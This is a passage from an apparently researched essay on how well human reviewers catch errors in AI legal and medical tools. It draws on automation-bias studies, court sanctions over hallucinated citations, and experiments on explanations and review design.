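The rest is easy to keep. Young saved the model, question, hint, reasoning, answer and time for each of 41,832 runs, and published the data. The main difficulties for a law firm are confidentiality and storage, since the record contains the client's contract. The firm also has to keep the record for as long as a dispute might take to arise. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs of high-risk systems for six months, which would have been too short to help this customer, even if the Act had covered its contract.

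Good records also let the customer test what caused an answer, and no explanation can replace that test. Suppose the saved prompt contains the note "counsel already approved this". The customer runs the prompt 100 times on the same version of the model, and the tool accepts the contract 92 times. The customer then removes the note and runs it another 100 times, and the tool accepts the contract 5 times. If the note never makes acceptance less likely, about 95% of the acceptances with the note (87 of 92) would not have happened without it. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the note caused the original answer. The customer can run this test only while the supplier still offers that version, so they should do it as soon as a dispute looks likely.

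The reviewer's part of the record needs the most caution. If the report appeared at 16:00 and she approved forty findings at 16:02, she cannot have checked them against the contract. We can conclude much less from an approval at 17:00, because she may have spent the hour on Schedule 3 or on another client's work.

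## Does human review catch AI errors?

People who review AI output fix some of its errors and miss many others. They also change some correct answers into wrong ones, so review improves the result only if the fixes outweigh the new mistakes.

### When review adds errors

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and o the wrong-override rate:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first term covers the AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers the correct answers that she makes wrong.

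Suppose a company's tool makes 40 judgements about clauses in each of 1,000 contracts, and 2% of the 40,000 judgements are wrong. That gives 800 errors and 39,200 correct judgements. If the company's lawyers override 0.5% of the correct ones, they add 196 errors.

| Catch rate | AI errors missed | Errors added | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 320 | 196 | 516 |
| 24.5% | 604 | 196 | 800 |
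| 20% | 640 | 196 | 836 |

If the lawyers catch 24.5% of the AI's errors, their review doesn't change the total number of errors. At lower catch rates, the company would have fewer errors without review.

The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for review to reduce total errors. If the tool's error rate fell to 0.5%, it would make 200 errors, and the same lawyers would add 199. They would have to catch almost every AI error to keep the total from rising. They might override a better tool less often, but a company that upgrades its tool can't assume that its old review process still helps.

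The formula also gives every error equal weight. At a catch rate of 20%, the lawyers correct 160 errors and add 196, so review still does more good than harm if the average error they correct is at least 1.23 times as harmful as the average error they add. That seems likely in contract review, where a wrong override often only means asking the supplier for an unnecessary change.

### What reviewers do with a wrong answer

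Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on a mark that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with five answers labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest that an AI system had.

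When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave marks that were 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought an AI had proposed it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

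A teacher who accepted the harsh mark would have been 3 points off. So teachers left almost half of a colleague's error uncorrected, even though they could work out the fair mark from the labels in front of them. They left more uncorrected when the mark was described as AI-generated, but most of the effect was present even when it was attributed to a colleague. No student's grade depended on the answers, so teachers might take more care with real pupils.

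It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because they considered it competent. But teachers in both versions rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's, which fits that explanation poorly.

Doctors also make more mistakes when they receive bad advice, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

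That average covers all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the faulty advice was probably larger still.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives both rates in the formula. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the table, the catch rate is the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion. The last column applies the formula with an AI error rate of 30% (12 in 40).

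| Radiologists | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Wrong ratings per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29 |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have gotten 30 of every 100 ratings wrong. Only the most experienced group did better than that, and only slightly. The study suggests that expertise helps and that a junior reviewer may add little. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time. A wrong rating on this scale also isn't necessarily a missed cancer.

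Some AI errors can't be detected from any single case. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a study in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Each recommendation may have looked reasonable by itself, since bias often shows only when someone compares many files. A lawyer who sees one contract at a time would have the same difficulty noticing that a tool consistently misreads one supplier's standard terms.

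### Are people and AI more accurate together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This result doesn't support the common assumption among companies that a person and an AI system will cover each other's weaknesses. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. It also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that involved creating something.

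The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, before current language models, but newer trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In the third, from 2026, AI improved their diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the last two trials.

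*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. In the study, 46 doctors, nearly all of them dermatologists, were given 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. The published counts for the resulting 736 decisions are detailed enough to calculate all the rates.

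| Who answers | Wrong answers | Share of 736 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 | 29.2% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 128 | 17.4% |
| AI alone | 92 | 12.5% |

The AI was wrong in 92 cases, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. In 48 of the 92 cases, the doctor started with the right answer, then kept it 31 times and abandoned it 17 times. Deference therefore explains only 17 of the 61 missed errors. In the other 44, the doctor's first answer was also wrong and the doctor never found the right one. A warning about automation bias would not have supplied it.

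The doctors also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer. They lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. If a radiologist and an AI both examine the same blurred image, the blur may mislead both, so their agreement proves less than it appears to. Similarly, if a lawyer reads only the clause an AI tool reports on, their agreement with the tool is weaker evidence because the clause may mislead both.

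In the same experiment, giving radiologists contextual information did improve their performance. A lawyer may also have context that the tool lacks, which may be the best reason to keep her involved as tools become more accurate. She may know that the supplier had a data breach last year, or that her client would walk away from the deal over a cap. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had no such advantage on the test questions, because the AI had all the information they had.

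### Where people and AI have worked well together

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

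Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results showed AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This is far better evidence than a test on written cases, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them long enough to learn which cancers the screening had missed. It shows that the arrangement as a whole worked, but not how often a radiologist found a cancer in a scan the software had scored as low-risk, which would be the catch rate. The software also directed attention to particular scans and areas, whereas the clause 14.2 report gave the lawyer a conclusion she had little reason to question.

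Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, also resisted most bad AI advice in a randomised trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that the researchers classed 12 readings as cases of harm from adopting its error. AI advice very rarely turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, though the pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those readings wrong without AI too.

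*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors in a real clinic copied a chatbot's conclusions into their notes. The researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. The doctors were evidently not pasting in its conclusions, but the result would be the same if they had ignored the chatbot. The researchers did not measure how often doctors caught the chatbot's errors.

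Results for legal work are also encouraging. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. Both tools they tested improved the quality of the work and made the students considerably more productive. Work done with one tool, which retrieved legal sources, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The other tool, OpenAI's o1-preview, deepened the students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations that they failed to remove. An earlier trial with GPT-4 had found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

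These trials are good evidence that AI can help people do legal work. But they compare finished work done with and without AI, so an improvement in average quality can hide a few serious errors that nobody caught.

### Invented citations in court

Much of the evidence from legal practice consists of failures that judges noticed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools and doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

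He may be right, but the count cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, which is the number of errors that lawyers corrected divided by the number that AI tools made. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, contains neither number. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fake cases that lawyers deleted before filing or that nobody noticed.

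Assuming courts spotted every filing with an invented citation, 2,334 failures would mean a catch rate of 77% if AI tools had put invented citations into 10,000 draft filings, and 99.8% if they had put them into a million. Any filings the courts missed would lower both rates. The recent decline could mean that tools invent fewer cases, people check more carefully, or some judges no longer mention the problem.

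Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, describes a separate UK collection of 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of them to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, but warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

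Individual cases show more about how review fails. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which a lawyer ignored her firm's policy on checking AI output, both sides cited nonexistent cases in a dispute over legal fees. The June 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists six such citations in three filings. The judge raised the problem herself after the court could not find the cases.

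The lawyer who ignored the policy represented the city. She was a partner at her firm and had attended training that covered AI. The court found that she used the firm's AI research software even though she knew it was not designed to cover Mississippi law. The lawyer who drafted the other side's filing worked alone and had no policy. Her AI drafting tool produced the same kind of error.

Each filing also carried the signature of a local lawyer who was supposed to supervise. Neither lawyer had checked the citations. One had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read, and this time he had not received the documents before she filed them. The judge called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

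The court removed all four lawyers from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. It also barred the two who had used AI from its cases for two years. Five days earlier, a federal appeals court had suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, which the law firm Steptoe discusses alongside *Withers*. The prospect of such penalties did not stop one of the four lawyers in *Withers* from filing two more documents with invented authorities in a bankruptcy case, two months after she apologised at the hearing.

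Reminders to check AI output can fail too. In a 2026 *Law Society Gazette* article, Joanna Goodman describes an English case, *Cork & Anor v Smith*, in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons submitted inaccurate material from an AI tool. The tool had repeatedly reminded the user to check citations against authoritative sources. When the judge queried a citation, the junior lawyer replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers responsible for the case did not know that the junior lawyer had used AI.

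In all these examples, someone could have caught the error by looking up a case. The failures show that lawyers sometimes skip even an easy check that their firm, their profession and the tool's own instructions all tell them to make. Because the check was easy, these examples provide little evidence about how hard AI errors are to detect.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Serious errors are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a contract tool makes one serious error in every 100 contracts, a lawyer who reviews two contracts a week will encounter about one a year. In the experiments on doctors and radiologists, 30% to 50% of the items contained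 planted errors, so the results may overstate how alert a reviewer would be at work.

An AI's past accuracy also gives people a reason to stop checking its work. At an error rate of 2%, a lawyer who carefully checks 50 findings will, on average, find nothing wrong with 49 of them. Dratsch and colleagues began their study with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but their figures don't show how much effect those ten had. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This is sensible if confident predictions are nearly always right, but it makes people less likely to catch the ones that are wrong.

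Reviewers don't necessarily become more cautious after seeing bad results. Digital Health Insights reports two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors saw what happened to each patient, which was enough to reveal the mistake. But in the second experiment, where the treatment had no effect, they failed to notice it. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study.

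Time pressure makes checking harder. The junior lawyer who had twenty minutes to approve forty findings could spend thirty seconds on each, enough to read a quotation but not to search for a conflicting schedule. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said that a brief containing invented authorities had reached him at the last minute. But more time doesn't always solve the problem, as the doctors in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case and their scores still fell.

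A reviewer may also suspect an error but leave it alone. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear it will turn out to be right or feel unqualified to challenge it. A junior lawyer who rejects a correct finding is responsible for the mistake herself, but she can share the blame with the tool if she approves a wrong one. Clinicians also defer more to an AI when they see its answer before forming their own, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

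Even an alert, confident reviewer with plenty of time would still have trouble catching omissions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A missing clause is among the hardest things to verify. Williams mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings omit binding appeal decisions. Checking that the cited cases exist would not reveal these omissions.

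An overall catch rate can hide this weakness. Suppose the 800 errors in the earlier example consist of 500 errors of commission and 300 errors of omission. If the lawyers catch 90% of the errors of commission and 10% of the omissions, they correct 450 + 30 = 480 errors, which is the 60% in the first row of the table. Of the 320 AI errors that remain, 270 are omissions. The share of omissions has risen from 38% to 84%, so most of the remaining AI errors are the kind that a second reviewer would also miss.

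### What nobody has measured for contracts

No one has published a catch rate for lawyers who review AI reports on contracts, because research on contract tools has concentrated on how often the tools are wrong. No one has published a wrong-override rate either, so it is unknown whether a typical company's review process falls above or below the 24.5% line in the example.

A single figure for how often lawyers catch AI errors in contract review would not be enough. A lawyer may catch nearly every invented quotation but almost never notice when the AI has missed a schedule that overrides a main clause. The share of errors she catches may also change between the first finding and the fortieth, or between a tool that errs once in ten findings and one that errs once in a thousand. Nobody has published tests of these differences with practising lawyers and real contracts. It is also unknown whether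 a lawyer who starts from an AI report finds more problems than she would by reading the contract without one.

The medical figures are a poor substitute for data on contract review. A lawyer can usually tell from the contract whether the tool was right, while a radiologist may need a biopsy to be sure of a diagnosis. But the lawyer may have to find one sentence in 80 pages, while the radiologist can see the whole image at once. Lawyers could plausibly catch a larger or smaller share of AI errors than the 20% to 46% in the mammogram study.

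Companies can't easily work out the figure from their own files either, because they can count the findings their lawyers changed but not the errors their lawyers missed. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman in an interview that AI mistakes in contracts stay hidden until something goes wrong. In the clause 14.2 example, the customer's records would have shown an approved report and no known errors for eighteen months, until the data breach.

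## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

In most experiments, showing people why an AI system gave its answer has either made no difference to how many errors they caught or made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations have helped mainly when they made the mistake easy to see.

Researchers in this field use the word "explanation" broadly, and many of the explanations they test are really justifications.

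### Early experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores. In this study, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

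*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 tasks from studies of this kind. In one of these studies, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that showed how much each feature counted towards its prediction. The people and the model together did no better than the more accurate of the two alone.

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA. It recruited 572 clinicians, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Each reviewed nine written cases, with chest X-rays, of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. The study randomly assigned some clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis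 of hospitalized patients* (2024).

According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their unaided level with a standard model and explanations. With a systematically biased model it fell 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations did expose the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who noticed this had good reason to discount the prediction, but overall, clinicians' performance did not recover.

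### Written explanations and source links

The clearest results on language models come from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked each of 308 US crowd workers eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system answered every question and got half of them wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three source links, both or neither.

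| What people saw | Accepted Theta's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit on wrong answers.

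The best format overall depends on how often the tool is right. At Theta's 50% accuracy, links alone gave the most correct final answers. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate tool, links with an explanation would do better once the tool was right more than about 57% of the time, because people would gain more from accepting its correct answers than they would lose by missing its errors. A lawyer worried about missing one ruinous clause might still prefer links alone.

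Even with links, people missed more than two thirds of the errors. They opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people clicked more often.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of the continent's population, followed by the figures 213 million out of 430 million. People corrected 30.3% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

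In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer. They showed 208 crowd workers an AI verdict on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third read neither. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on.

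People then chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so the experiment measured whether they doubted a verdict, not whether they could correct it. They used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they had a verdict explanation, 32% when they had an uncertainty explanation and 36% when they had neither. For correct verdicts, the figures were 76%, 71% and 73%, in the same order. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant.

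The explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all of it, compared with 57% of those given a verdict explanation and 55% of those given an uncertainty explanation. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, perhaps because the explanations drew on the same two documents. Skipping evidence would matter more if the answer were in a document the explanation didn't mention.

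### Displayed uncertainty

An AI system can also show a certainty score with each verdict. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of the rest. But the scores could not help them identify the correct verdicts, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts at each level of certainty were wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Eighty people each answered ten questions. They were given an AI answer to each question, and six of the ten AI answers were right.

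| What people saw | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong ones | Own final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing probabilities made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, so their overall accuracy did not improve. The language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, and only that group beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This is the best result for written explanations in any of these experiments, but each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections and accuracy, which is probably a copying error, so the result on corrections in particular needs repeating.

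The advantage disappeared on visual puzzles that asked people to find the missing panel of a pattern. People given a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people given probabilities. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups received answers from different AI models.

In another version, 27 people solved the puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar finding, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong.

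*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review supports the experimental results of Bansal, Kim and their colleagues with largely separate evidence, because it excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of this work.

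### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI draws the path, she only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

They contrast two examples of highlighting. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states this, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the other, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does praise the effects, but it ends by calling the film terrible, which a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss.

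Fok and Weld judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of their 29 tasks. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better together, but just as much so without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known.

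Their account implies that faithfulness matters less than people suppose, at least for a single decision. If an AI guesses an answer and then finds a sentence that proves it, the sentence doesn't faithfully explain how the AI reached the answer, but the reader can still use it to check the answer. A list of the model's numerical weights may not help her do that, even if the list is faithful.

### Is checking worth the effort?

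Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from a person's choice between checking an AI's answer, which takes effort, and accepting it, which takes none but risks a mistake. People will check more often if an explanation makes checking easier or if a correct answer is worth more to them.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall. The results mostly matched the account:

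- On easy and medium mazes, highlighting the path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On hard mazes, where solving the puzzle unaided took much more work, people accepted fewer of them and were more accurate overall.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path but were tedious to follow. They worked no better than showing the answer alone.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
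- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The two accounts overlap, because Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree and effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues add most with their bonus experiment, in which people checked more carefully for 50 cents even though the explanations were equally verifiable at both rates of pay.

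Differences in the effort needed to check an explanation may also account for Cohen and colleagues' mixed results. A reader can check a clear argument about a logic question line by line, but a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, like the written maze directions.

### Applying both accounts to clause 14.2

Like the praise in the film review, the quotation from clause 14.2 is genuine and easy to verify, but it cannot prove that the rest of the contract contains no cap.

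Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in mazes. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that it has none. On their account, quotations should help the lawyer confirm a cap the tool finds but not catch one it misses.

The effort account predicts that the lawyer will check the quotation and read no further. A full reading may be worth more to the client than the effort it takes. But unlike the maze solvers, who earned their 50 cents for themselves, the lawyer does the reading today to spare the client a loss that might come eighteen months later.

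Neither account addresses whether the quotation is worse than no explanation, which depends on whether she would have opened the schedules without it. Warren and colleagues found that people with explanations opened less of the evidence, which suggests that the quotation could do harm by making a small check feel like a complete one.

Explanations might help reviewers more if they showed the evidence for each possible answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the nearest of three exits. They expect that drawing the path to its chosen exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The equivalent for a contract is to show the best passage for "uncapped" beside the best passage for "capped". *ContraVis* (2026) describes a tool that displays conflicting contract passages in context. The three experts who tried it found this useful for checking possible contradictions,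 but the study had no comparison group, and only one expert said they would use the tool in their own work.

Such a display cannot show a schedule that the software never loaded. In that case the lawyer needs an accurate list of the files the tool read. Faithfulness matters more here than Fok and Weld allow, because a false list would wrongly reassure her. She might overlook even an accurate list, just as the clinicians ignored the bone-density highlights, but "Schedule 3: not read" is much easier to understand than a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

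### What the successes have in common

In the experiments where explanations or sources helped, people could usually see something wrong, such as a path that crossed a wall, or population figures or a linked page that contradicted the answer. Checking took less work than solving the problem from scratch, and people knew enough to recognise the mistake. Checking the quotation from clause 14.2 also takes less work than starting from scratch, and reviewers know enough to recognise a mistake in it, but nothing in the quotation is wrong.

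Some medical findings are also positive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. In some cases, the reader and the AI were both wrong at first, and the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction led the reader to the right one. An explanation can apparently prompt someone to reconsider even when it supports the wrong conclusion.

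Other positive results don't show whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made people trust the AI would have improved their scores. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

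### Do these results apply to lawyers?

The percentages from these experiments probably do not apply to contract review. Kim and colleagues paid people $3.75 to answer trivia questions chosen because most people get them wrong. A lawyer knows that schedules can override clauses, and she could lose a client over a mistake. But in most of these experiments, 40% or 50% of the AI's answers were wrong, which may have made participants more alert than a lawyer would be at work. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were working in their own field, and explanations still did not help them catch the AI's errors.

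The limits on what an explanation can reveal also apply to every reader, however experienced.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from legal work. A default judgment is one a court grants because the defendant did not respond. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students checked debt-collection files, averaging about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements. Half the reviews used an AI tool that gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the supporting quotations in the original documents.

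Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than students without it. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted a few that the other students avoided. The comparison group had no AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations.

The details fit the verifiability account. Students gained most on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment, which a quotation can prove. Tracing who had owned the debt meant connecting several documents, as the cap in Schedule 3 does. Six of the reviewed files had a defect of that kind, and students found three with the tool and three without it. Six files are too few to prove anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that the overall gain extends to clauses that interact.

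*Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, tested AI highlighting and AI summaries with 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting in the text cut the time they took by 30%, without a measured loss of quality according to Worledge and colleagues, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, where she may notice things the AI did not mark. That could help with Schedule 3, but only if she reads as far as the schedules.

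None of these experiments tested practising lawyers on the same contract findings with and without explanations. A large firm could run that test by giving half its reviewers the clause 14.2 report with the quotation and the other half the same report without it, then counting how many in each group opened Schedule 3.

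## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

Explanations seldom make reviewers catch more errors, but a company can also change what reviewers do before they see the AI's answer, which outputs they check, and who else looks at those outputs. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly outside law. Some help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, but all of them take time or money, and reviewers still miss some errors.

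### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already written down her own answer will notice if the AI's is different. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" steps, which interrupt automatic acceptance. Crowd workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. In one version people answered first and could then revise, in another they had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

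When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people with a forcing step followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed (57% against 56%). The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

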